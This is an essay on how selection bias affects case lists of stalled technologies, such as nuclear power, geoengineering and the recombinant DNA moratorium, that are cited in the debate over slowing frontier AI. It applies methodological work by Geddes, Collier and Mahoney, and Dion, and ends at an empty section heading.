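# Selection Bias in Case Studies of Stalled Technologies, and What the Cases Show About AI

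## The case lists and the three claims they are used to support

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), a case list is a set of technologies that, in the compiler's view, people restricted, delayed or gave up. Typical entries are nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere). Writers use the lists as evidence on whether governments, companies or scientists could slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The strength of this evidence depends on how the compilers chose their cases. A list has selection bias if its cases differ systematically from the wider set that a reader takes them to represent.

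The lists are meant to counter the view that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) linked that view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, though it doesn't specify when. Grace replied that people pursue very few of the technologies they could, and she listed valuable ones that people had slowed out of caution.

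Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still defend the opposing view in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that bans can delay the water but not change where it ends up. The three write for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. As evidence, they cite inventors who reached the same result independently, such as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who developed irrigation, street grids and currency without any contact with each other. Drago (2025) replied within the month in *Technocalvinism*, rejecting total technological determinism.

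### Terms

*Restraint* is a decision not to develop or use a technology despite an apparent incentive to do so. A machine for spreading caviar on roads, one of Grace's examples, would not benefit its maker, so not building one is not restraint.

A *restriction* is a law, rule, norm or funding decision that limits work on a technology or its use. It can bind people who would otherwise go ahead. A scientist in China showed no restraint when he used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, and the authorities enforced a restriction by sending him to prison.

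A *stall* is a period in which a technology advances or spreads much more slowly than expected, whatever the cause. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace cites this eleven-year stall, which involved neither restriction nor restraint, as a delay that nobody was trying to cause.

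The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the technology without the restriction. It is hard to establish because several causes usually act at once. SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment, ended in April 2012 after more than 50 campaign groups had signed a letter against it. Some of its engineers had also applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon, and the project's principal scientist gave that conflict of interest as the reason for cancelling. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that public pressure raised the probability of cancellation by 10 to 30 percentage points. Even a precise estimate for this one experiment would not show whether geoengineering as a whole would have advanced further without the pressure.

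The *base rate* is the share of all comparable technologies, listed or not, that stalled. A list of stalled technologies is not enough to calculate it, because the calculation must also include the technologies that went ahead.

### How the compilers made the lists

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases. He wanted lessons for strategy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He presented the project in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. His list includes cases of delay, restraint and abandonment after development, whether one actor decided alone, several coordinated, or outsiders imposed the decision. He rated each case for the strength of the restraint and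 how well it transfers to AGI, and he called the ratings subjective.

Cases qualify under this inclusion rule whatever the reason for the delay, so the examples are very mixed. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, seemingly because nobody saw the opportunity. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network, and the United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit. By the definitions above, the flying shuttle is at most a stall, because nobody made a decision about it.

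Maas concedes that many of the 160 candidates need much more analysis, that motives are often hard to establish, and that some actors apparently gave up because they thought the technology unworkable or too expensive. He adds that several features that seem to have helped restraint in the past, such as a long development path with no profitable product along the way, look absent or weaker in AI. He still expects surveys like his to undercount restraint.

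Four months after that essay, Grace published a list of ten items, with some inspiration from Maas's spreadsheet, from the essay and from GPT-3, an early language model by OpenAI. She required two things: that a technology have, at her guess, substantial economic value, and that research or uptake appear drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. The flying shuttle would not qualify. Her items include:

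- medical research, with the example of a vaccine against strep A, on which US regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s
- nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering
- genetically modified food, gene drives and early work on recombinant DNA, all in one item
- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons
- the cloning and genetic modification of humans
- recreational drugs.

Another item, research on human subjects, is based largely on her own difficulties with ethics and privacy rules while running a survey. The tenth item is a conjecture that fields scientists find embarrassing contain more examples, and it names no stalled technology.

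Grace wrote to persuade people worried about AI that slowing it down deserved consideration, though she said she was undecided about whether any near-term attempt was a good idea. The list is one step in that argument, and she acknowledges that the weapons may not be useful, that she may have misread the privacy rules, and that she had no time to review further candidates. Her rule also depends heavily on judgement. The economic value is a guess, and she calls progress "slower than it could be" without working out how fast each item could have progressed.

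AI Impacts then tried to collect cases more systematically through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers situations in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits would not count, because the lawsuits would harm the company itself. AI Impacts wants to find out when concerns about harm to others can overcome a large incentive. Its staff look for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work on related topics. They then pick a promising example and answer a standard set of questions about it.

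AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists fourteen cases, three of which the project investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For each of the three, it gives the actors, an estimate of the value forgone, the period, and a short explanation. The other eleven are described as "plausible" but uninvestigated, and include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer), nanotechnology, airships, and dietary restrictions in most or all human cultures. A separate section on other failures to pursue an apparent gain has three more uninvestigated entries, including the "AI winters", in which interest in the field collapsed.

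Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts carried out the three case studies, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Korzekwa warned that he had written with somewhat more confidence than he felt. His main reason for doubt was that it remained unclear who could have captured the value of these technologies. Under the inclusion rule, eligibility depends on this, so even the three best-researched entries may not belong on the list. Korzekwa also thought the cases' relevance to AI would depend on facts not yet known, such as whether powerful AI needs large facilities that are easy to track.

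Harrison asked instead whether protest against AI could work. He was answering *The Coming Wave*, in which the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argues from the history of general-purpose technologies that attempts at containment fail in the long run. Harrison thought these technologies were the wrong comparison, because individual tinkerers developed electricity and the printing press, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. He looked for technologies with similar forces behind their development and similar motives for restraining them, and kept those that protest might have influenced. He counts public advocacy, such as open letters, as protest. His cases are geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops.

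He researched each of them for two to four hours, except GM crops, and wrote that he might have overlooked important historical factors. For a companion piece on GM crops, *Go Mobilize: Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, he spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveyed six expert historians. He also disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests.

The sceptics also have a list, of restrictions that failed. Barnett and colleagues cite the attempts of Catholic monarchies to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, American controls on encryption in the 1990s, and international efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. They describe no search for cases. They treat a technology as relevant if it provides a capability with no substitute, and they exclude nuclear power on that ground. They use the list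 to argue for speeding up automation, which is also their company's business, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

The lists of restraint were not compiled independently. Grace, AI Impacts and Harrison all include nuclear power and geoengineering. Grace and Harrison both thank Maas for his help, and Grace also thanks Heninger and Korzekwa. Agreement between the lists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists would be. The dated versions are also a few years old, running from August 2022 to October 2023. In April 2026 the AI Impacts list had not changed since Heninger edited it on 23 October 2023, and it still had eleven cases to be investigated.

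### Existence, frequency and cause

A reader can draw three different claims from such a list. An existence claim is that restraint is possible, because it has happened at least once. A frequency claim is that restraint is common, or that it is rare. A causal claim is that some factor causes restraint or makes it last. Both camps make all three, often within a few paragraphs.

| Claim | From writers who think restraint can work | From writers who doubt it |
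|---|---|---|
| Existence | Harrison: "several cases in which we have said no to powerful corporate and geopolitical incentives" | Barnett and colleagues, on transformative technologies: "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities" |
| Frequency | Grace: deliberate slowing for the sake of caution "is commonplace" | Suleyman, as Harrison quotes him: "proliferation is the default" |
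| Cause | Korzekwa: "Social norms can generate strong disincentives for pursuing a technology" | Barnett and colleagues: "It is easy to constrain a technology when there are readily available substitutes" |

An existence claim needs only one sound case, so a long list mainly guards against some of its entries being wrong. But it is hard to agree on what counts as a sound case. Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparently genuine counterexample, but they limit their thesis to technologies that quickly bring overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to do so. They also allow that delay may be possible. Grace expects that nobody will avoid AGI forever, but that huge efforts might delay it by a couple of years, which she thinks could well be worthwhile. The two camps therefore contradict each other less on existence than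 their titles suggest, because one denies that people can permanently give up a technology of overwhelming value, while the other asserts that people can slow a valuable one.

A list of cases alone can't show how often technologies stall, because that requires a base rate. Suppose that all of Maas's 160 candidates survived scrutiny. They would make up 16 per cent of 1,000 comparable technologies, but only 1.6 per cent of 10,000. The first share would fit the word "commonplace" tolerably well and the second would not. Counting the entries is also a problem because they differ in scope. Grace puts modified food and gene drives in a single item, while AI Impacts gives airships their own entry.

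One entry in the Verfassungsblog essay does include a total. States undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But this proportion describes states' decisions about a weapon that already existed elsewhere or soon would, so it does not show what share of technologies the world as a whole left undeveloped.

The causal claim is the one AI Impacts set out to investigate, and it matters most to anyone who wants to know how to slow AI or prevent others from slowing it. Testing it requires comparing cases that differ in the supposed cause. Korzekwa offers a partial comparison. The cost of building nuclear plants fell with experience in both France and the United States until about 1970, then rose in both, but much more gradually in France. He attributes the general reversal to regulation and public opposition, which reduced the number of plants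 and so the chance to learn from building them. Comparing two countries with the same technology is a better test than studying one alone, although France and the United States differ in much besides their rules. Harrison estimates the effects of protest by comparing what happened with an imagined history in which nobody protested. Each estimate is his own judgement, made after only a few hours' research in every case except modified crops.

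Selection bias does not harm these claims equally: a list can be good enough for one of them and nearly worthless for another.

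## Choosing cases by how they ended

A list of stalled technologies leaves out every technology that went ahead, because its compiler chose the cases by their result. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, or selection on the dependent variable (the variable a study tries to explain). *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Barbara Geddes, 1990) showed how this practice could lead researchers to wrong conclusions. It was common at the time in comparative politics, the study of how politics differs between countries.

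Suppose countries A and B grew quickly and countries C to G did not. A researcher who studies only A and B can find out what they have in common. According to Geddes, that is half the information needed, because C to G may have the same characteristics. Researchers who stop at A and B usually assume, without checking, that the other countries lack those characteristics.

### Labour repression and economic growth

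Geddes's main example concerns Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all industrialised rapidly after 1960. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth. Several scholars concluded, for plausible reasons, that this control had helped the economy. Some argued that foreign investors required it, and others that an export industry needed cheap, skilled and disciplined workers.

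To test the idea, Geddes started with Taiwan and all the developing countries for which the World Bank collected data. She then left out rich oil exporters, communist states, countries at civil war for more than a third of the period, and countries with fewer than a million people. She measured growth with the World Bank's figures on income per head from 1960 to 1982. No standard measure of labour repression existed, so she scored each country from 1 to 4 using the US State Department's reports on human rights. India scored 1 because it had free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes. South Korea and Brazil scored 3. Chile under military rule scored 4, the level for countries where the government banned or fully controlled unions or stopped strikes, or where workers faced severe violence.

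The five fast-growing countries all scored fairly high on labour repression, but among them, more repression did not go with more growth. Across the wider set of developing countries, governments repressed labour just as often in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones. The slope of growth against repression was slightly negative, and differences in repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the differences in growth (R squared = 0.07).

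She also tried the seven countries that specialists on East Asia knew best, and the relation looked strong, with an R squared of 0.56. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing countries by region amounted to choosing them by growth. A compiler of technology cases can do the same unintentionally. Someone who looks only at nuclear engineering and biotechnology, two heavily regulated fields, will find a higher rate of stalls than in technology generally, even after including every technology in those fields.

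Geddes's test compared only two variables, and she accepted that a relation might reappear once researchers controlled for others, so she did not claim to have disproved the theory about labour.

Geddes distinguished two errors. The first is to treat a characteristic that all the chosen cases share as a cause of the outcome. For example, a historian might notice that all five countries had both high growth and high repression, and conclude that repression caused growth. The second is to assume that a relation found among the chosen cases, or the absence of one, also holds in the whole population. A careless statistician might conclude that repression had no effect because growth did not rise with it among the five. Geddes thought the five countries supported neither conclusion.

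### The same list in two different histories

To see the first error, imagine that 200 technologies met opposition from rival firms, scientists, officials or the public, and that 20 of them stalled, 16 amid public alarm. A reader who wants to know whether public alarm stops technologies also needs to know how many of the other 180, which went ahead, met with public alarm. A reader who sees only the 20 stalled cases may well conclude that alarm stops technologies.

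| | Stalled | Went ahead | Share that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history, with alarm | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| First history, without alarm | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Second history, with alarm | 16 | 36 | 31% |
| Second history, without alarm | 4 | 144 | 3% |

The list of stalls is the same in both histories. In the first, the public was alarmed about most new technologies, and those that caused alarm stalled no more often than the rest. In the second, those that caused alarm were about eleven times as likely to stall as the rest.

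Closer study of the 20 entries could still be worthwhile. For example, the minutes of a cancelled project might show that its managers gave up because of protests. But they wouldn't show how often protests have that effect, and a compiler who documented all 16 cases this way would still know nothing about the 144 or 36 alarming technologies that went ahead. Korzekwa's lesson that social norms can create strong disincentives has the same limitation, insofar as it rests on three technologies that stalled. Harrison's list is a partial exception because it includes fossil fuels, which are still widely used despite decades of protest.

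The second error comes from comparing the entries on a list with each other. Maas, for instance, rated each of his candidates for the strength of the restraint, so a reader might ask what the strong cases have that the weak ones lack. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, the political scientists Collier and Mahoney (1996) used an invented data set to show why the answer would be unreliable. Across all their cases, the outcome rises by 0.77 points for each one-point increase in the explanatory variable. Among cases with an outcome of 120 or more, on a scale that runs to 200, it rises by only 0.18 points.

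The cut-off produces this drop because a case with a low value on the explanatory variable can reach 120 only if something else has pushed it up. The low-value cases that remain are therefore unusual. Similarly, a technology that stalled with hardly any public alarm probably had something else against it, such as a high price. Comparing high-alarm cases with cases like that will make alarm seem to matter less than it does. So although readers of a list can overrate a cause by looking at what the entries share, they can also underrate it by comparing the entries with each other.

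### Which technologies belong in the comparison

Adding technologies that went ahead seems to be the obvious remedy. It is much less clear which ones to add, and Collier and Mahoney disagreed with Geddes about this.

They agreed that a study of fast growth must include slow-growing countries. But they doubted that selection bias explained Geddes's result on labour, because restricting a sample to high-growth countries should weaken a correlation, as in their invented data. Geddes had instead found a strong correlation among the successful East Asian countries and none in the wider set.

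Collier and Mahoney suspected that Geddes found little correlation between labour repression and growth because of the comparison countries she chose. The theory covered fairly advanced developing countries whose industry served the home market, and exporters at any level of development. Her further test, on advanced countries only, apparently left out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, three poorer exporters. Collier and Mahoney also disagreed with her about Chile and Argentina, where they thought powerful labour movements had contributed to economic crises that were followed by both repression and low growth. With these changes, they expected the advanced countries to show a substantial positive correlation, though they called this conclusion tentative. The best-known demonstration of selection bias is therefore open to dispute, but both sides accept that a researcher has to look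 at countries with the opposite outcome.

To choose comparison cases, Collier and Mahoney borrowed the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's idea of a contrast space, the set of alternatives that makes an outcome worth explaining. Someone who asks why a country grew fast wants to know why it grew fast instead of slowly, so slow-growing countries belong in the comparison. For technologies, the contrast depends on what the compiler wants to know. Grace asks why people held back valuable technologies out of caution, so the comparison should include valuable technologies that people pursued despite similar worries. Maas's wider list includes the flying shuttle, whose late arrival apparently had nothing to do with caution. A useful comparison for the shuttle would be an invention that people thought of as soon as it became possible.

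Collier and Mahoney also thought it unrealistic to expect case-study researchers to compare settings in which causes work differently. Their example was the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign threats help to start revolutions. Geddes tested it on nine Latin American countries. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the following 20 years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and only one, in Bolivia, that fitted the theory. But Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states without a colonial past and expressly excluded Mexico and Bolivia, so the Latin American results may show only that revolutions have other causes there.

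The debate about technology has similar disputes over scope, such as Harrison's exclusion of electricity and the printing press, and the limits Barnett and colleagues put on their thesis. Such limits are reasonable if the causes work differently outside them. But a writer who sets the limits after seeing how the cases ended can use them to remove cases that don't fit, which is again selecting on the outcome.

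Negative cases are those in which the outcome did not occur. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, proposed that researchers include only those in which it was possible. In a study of stalled technologies, the negative cases are the technologies that went ahead, and researchers would include only those that might have stalled.

In the first history above, alarm made no difference, since 10 per cent of the technologies stalled with or without it. If a researcher adds 1,800 kitchen gadgets and other minor products that nobody had any reason to hold back, none of which caused alarm or stalled, the stall rate without alarm drops from 4 in 40 to 4 in 1,840, or about 0.2 per cent. These irrelevant cases make a stall appear 46 times as likely with alarm as without it.

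The principle is harder to apply when the two sides disagree about what is possible. Barnett and colleagues believe that nobody can permanently hold back a technology of overwhelming value. If a researcher accepted this and excluded all such technologies, restraint would look more common among the remaining cases, and those cases could not test the claim. A fairer criterion might include every technology that some government or company had the power to restrict and that a substantial group wanted restricted. Applying it would require extensive historical research on technologies now so ordinary that nobody remembers the arguments about them.

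### Claims that a list of stalls can test

Geddes thought cases chosen by their outcome were ideal for finding out how an event came about and for developing theories about its causes, but that they could not be used to test those theories. The political scientist Douglas Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, defended their use for one kind of theory.

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows it. To find out whether a political crisis is necessary for a revolution, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis came before each. Crises that passed without a revolution are irrelevant, because a necessary condition doesn't have to produce the outcome every time.

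This changes the meaning of Geddes's Latin American results. If foreign threat is necessary for revolution but not sufficient, the seven defeats without a revolution do not count against the theory. The revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 do, unless a looser definition of foreign threat covers them. Dion makes a similar point about labour. Frederic Deyo, one of the scholars Geddes criticised, had called the submission of unions a "prerequisite" of development in East Asia. If he meant that it was a necessary condition, fast-growing countries were the right ones to examine.

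Dion also calculated how many cases such a test requires. He compared the hypothesis that a condition is always present when the outcome occurs with the hypothesis that it is present half the time, and started by treating the two as equally likely. One case in which the condition is present raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 67 per cent. Four in a row raise it to 94 per cent, and a fifth raises it past 95. A single case without the condition reduces it to zero. The test requires many more cases if the condition is common anyway. Dion needs about 13 in a row to reach 95 per cent if the alternative is that the condition is present 80 per cent of the time, and about 29 if the alternative is 90 per cent.

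Four of the 200 technologies in the example stalled without public alarm, which is enough to show that a stall does not require alarm. If all 20 stalled technologies had met alarm, a reader would still need to know how common alarm was among the 180 that went ahead. In the first history, 80 per cent of those 180 met alarm, so it would take about 13 stalled cases, all with alarm, to be 95 per cent confident that a stall requires it. In the second history only 20 per cent did, so two cases would be enough.

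Real lists can be used in the same way. Penicillin stalled for eleven years although nobody restricted it, which refutes the idea that only restrictions produce long delays. Barnett and colleagues respond to a single entry, human cloning, by narrowing their thesis. Dion considers this a good use of exceptions, because having to explain them may lead a researcher to improve the theory.

The test fails if the compiler used the supposed condition to find the cases. Grace and AI Impacts both require that concern about harm or ethics played a part, so every genuine entry on their lists involves such concern. Neither list can therefore show whether a stall requires it. Dion suspected a milder form of this problem in Skocpol's work. Skocpol came to the French case through the literature on political development in Western Europe, which tends to emphasise crises of the state, so she was more likely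 to encounter revolutions that followed one.

Some necessary conditions are trivial. Presidential elections require oxygen, as Dion remarks, but nobody would explain an election by it. Even a useful necessary condition gives limited guidance. If every stall had needed a government with the power to enforce it, campaigners would know they needed such a government, but not how often such governments had tried to stop a technology and failed.

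### Lists of unfounded fears

People who think that society worries too much about new technology compile their own lists of fears that turned out to be wrong. These lists also select on the outcome. People have to use a technology to find out that it is harmless, so every fear on the lists concerns a technology that went ahead. The lists omit feared technologies that stalled, as well as those that went ahead and did the predicted harm. The failed restrictions that Barnett and colleagues cite, such as Britain's ban on exporting machinery, likewise all concern technologies that spread anyway.

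Drawing cases at random from the technologies in use today would not remove the bias. Geddes describes a comparable problem in studying states. Suppose every state that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century lost its wars and disappeared. By the eighteenth century all surviving states would have the innovation, so even a random sample of them would contain no evidence that it had mattered.

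A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, used this kind of reasoning in a discussion about pausing AI. The reader argued that changes that happen despite opposition are usually for the better, but that when opponents are correct, they usually win and the change never happens. The good record of the changes that happened is therefore a poor reason to ignore the next opponents. The reader still thought that people who expect disaster from AI were probably wrong.

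The argument is right about which cases are missing, but how much they could change the conclusion depends on how many there are. In the first history, 160 technologies caused alarm and 16 of these stalled. If correct opponents win more than half the time, fewer than 32 of the alarms (20 per cent) can have been correct, because otherwise more than 16 technologies would have stalled. In the second history, only 52 technologies caused alarm, so the same limit allows up to about 60 per cent of the alarms to have been correct. The objection is therefore strong only where a large share of feared technologies stalled. Where few did, it implies that most fears were wrong, as the compilers of unfounded fears believe.

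It is also doubtful that opponents who are right usually win, at least in time to prevent the harm. Opponents of CFCs were right, and governments eventually restricted the chemicals, but by then manufacturers had sold them for decades and they had damaged the ozone layer. In other cases, opponents win without anyone establishing that they were right. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, and a ban on trials prevents people from learning whether a vaccine is safe.

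Measuring how often opponents win when they are right would require judging whether each stalled technology would have done harm. Another reader of Hanson's blog observed that the evidence on what is lost by blocking a technology comes from regional cases, where other regions carried on with it, which gives an imperfect comparison. If the whole world stopped, there would be no such comparison.

The same discussion shows that people can disagree about whether a technology stalled. One participant called nuclear energy the classic example of a change that opponents had blocked indefinitely. Another replied with figures they had not checked from an AI search tool, which listed 94 operating reactors in the United States, 63 in China and 57 in France. When told that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger, the sceptic objected that the same was true of trains, antibiotics and computers.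 Depending on the threshold, nuclear energy can count as stalled or as a technology that went ahead despite public fear. A stall rate means little unless it is based on the same threshold for every technology in the set.

The date at which a case study ends also matters. Geddes criticised the economist Albert Hirschman's study of Chilean inflation, which ended in 1961, after two years in which prices had risen by only 5 and 10 per cent. Inflation had been 33 per cent in 1959, and it soon climbed again. Collier and Mahoney thought her unfair to Hirschman, because he had allowed for a renewed rise in a sentence that she cut from her quotation. They also argued that a badly timed end date produces errors, but not consistently in one direction. Someone compiling cases of stalled technologies in 1938, ten years after Fleming's observation, could reasonably have recorded penicillin as a drug that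 nobody would ever make.

### Nuclear weapons programmes, including those that succeeded

Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Because the count includes programmes that produced a bomb, it can be used to estimate roughly what share were abandoned, unlike a list of only stalled technologies. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If all the other programmes count as abandoned, including that of South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them, the share is 22 out of 31 or 29 out of 38, which is between 71 and 76 per cent.

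This rate is the share of governments that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme but ended up without the weapons. It depends on what counts as "considered", which may cover anything from a few discussions among officials to years of engineering. Governments presumably find it easier to drop a proposal than a half-built facility, so counting only advanced programmes would probably give a lower rate.

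States that never considered the bomb are missing from the total. Including every country would raise the share without nuclear weapons to about 95 per cent, but most of the added countries could not realistically have built them, so they do not belong in the comparison under the possibility principle. Some rich industrial countries could have, and if any of them rejected the idea so early that no programme is on record, the count omits what may be the strongest cases of restraint.

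One successful programme is enough to bring a technology into existence. Suppose that 31 states each had a 71 per cent chance of giving up and decided independently. The chance that all of them would give up is about 1 in 40,000. With only five states, it would be 18 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments do not decide independently. A rival's bomb may push them to continue, and an ally's protection may persuade them to stop. But the figures show that a weapon can be almost certain to appear even when about three-quarters of the participants give up. The first governments to try also had to decide without knowing whether anyone could build such a weapon, an uncertainty that most of the others did not face.

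## Why dramatic and long-running cases are over-represented

Most technologies have no equivalent of the count of nuclear weapons programmes, so people who compile cases depend on the stalls they happen to know about. AI Impacts' staff find cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. These methods favour stalls that were dramatic enough for people to remember, or that lasted long enough for many people to notice.

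### How memory favours dramatic events

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters to compare causes of death in the United States. The researchers regarded the League members as some of the best-informed people in town. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes, and for each pair participants chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times more likely it was.

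Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose stroke as the more common cause of death. The students' average estimate (a geometric mean) was that accidents were 25 times as common. The students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many as tornadoes.

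In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Even after accounting for this pattern, they tended to overestimate sensational causes, such as floods and homicide, and to underestimate undramatic ones, such as diabetes and tuberculosis. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed an explanation called the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

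Newspapers were a possible source of the error. Lichtenstein and colleagues checked 184 days of the local daily newspaper and counted 278 reported deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. The researchers also explained the bias to 30 new students and asked them to avoid it, but these students did no better than others who had heard no warning.

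Later studies support only part of this. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data with two replications, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three countries. But only the American participants overestimated them, and the combined data gave moderate evidence that there was no such effect. People's estimates matched deaths among people they knew more closely than they matched media coverage. Pachur compared only how people ranked the causes, so he may have missed smaller distortions.

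This is only partly reassuring for lists of technologies, because the participants judged causes of death that were already listed for them, including diabetes, while a compiler who is brainstorming has to think of the cases first. The finding that the press over-reports dramatic events did replicate, and compilers search that kind of written record. Asking other people for cases may not correct the bias if they have read the same essays. None of these experiments involved technologies, so they can't show how strong the effect is on a case list.

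Forgetting can make stalls seem rarer, and more often dramatic, than they were. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 technologies stalled, 20 of them dramatically, and that a compiler remembers half of the dramatic stalls and 5 per cent of the others. The compiler will list 14 stalls instead of 100, and 10 of those 14 (71 per cent) will be dramatic, although the true share is 20 per cent.

The compiler may overestimate or underestimate the share of technologies that stalled. If 40 of the 900 technologies that went ahead were dramatic, the compiler will remember 63 of the 900, and stalls will seem to make up 18 per cent of all technologies instead of 10. If 300 were dramatic, perhaps because technologies in wide use have more accidents, the compiler will remember 180, and stalls will seem to make up only 7 per cent.

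Lichtenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people estimated frequencies with somewhat less bias after they had to work hard to produce specific examples. A compiler of case studies might partly reduce the bias in a similar way by going through one field at a time, for instance by checking what became of every project in a research agency's budget for a given year.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

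In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They used a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg, who had already postponed some of his experiments because he could not be sure they were safe for his staff.

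Berg's committee met in April 1974, and its letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have, or new combinations of resistance
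- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked researchers to carefully weigh experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but not to stop them. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Some scientists intended to do the deferred work. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg was shocked to learn that researchers who had requested plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier. Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it.

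In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should proceed with safeguards matched to the risk. The main precautions for minimal-risk experiments included lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. High-risk experiments required air locks, showers on leaving, and bacteria and plasmids that could not spread outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA that contained toxin genes.

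The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Federal, state and local legislators proposed legal controls during the 1970s, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The general pause on the two types of experiment therefore lasted about seven months. It was a clear case of restraint, because scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do, but it was hardly a stall. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly and that having common rules helped the work afterwards. Useful products did take longer than scientists had predicted at the time of Asilomar, but Berg attributes this to unexpected difficulties in manipulating genes. Grace includes early recombinant DNA work in her list, but a pause this short and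 narrow hardly meets her requirement of a drastic slowdown.

Later accounts can also make a famous pause seem larger than it was. The National Library of Medicine describes the letter as a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, without limiting it to the two types. Someone compiling cases from that description would record a halt to the whole field.

The case is famous largely because it happened in public. Sixteen journalists attended the conference, and Berg says people often call for another Asilomar when a new technology causes controversy. He doubts that one would work for subjects such as embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, they all wanted the research to continue, and they settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. If a dozen laboratories had privately agreed to a similar pause, it would probably not appear on any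 list of cases.

### Do accidents cause restrictions?

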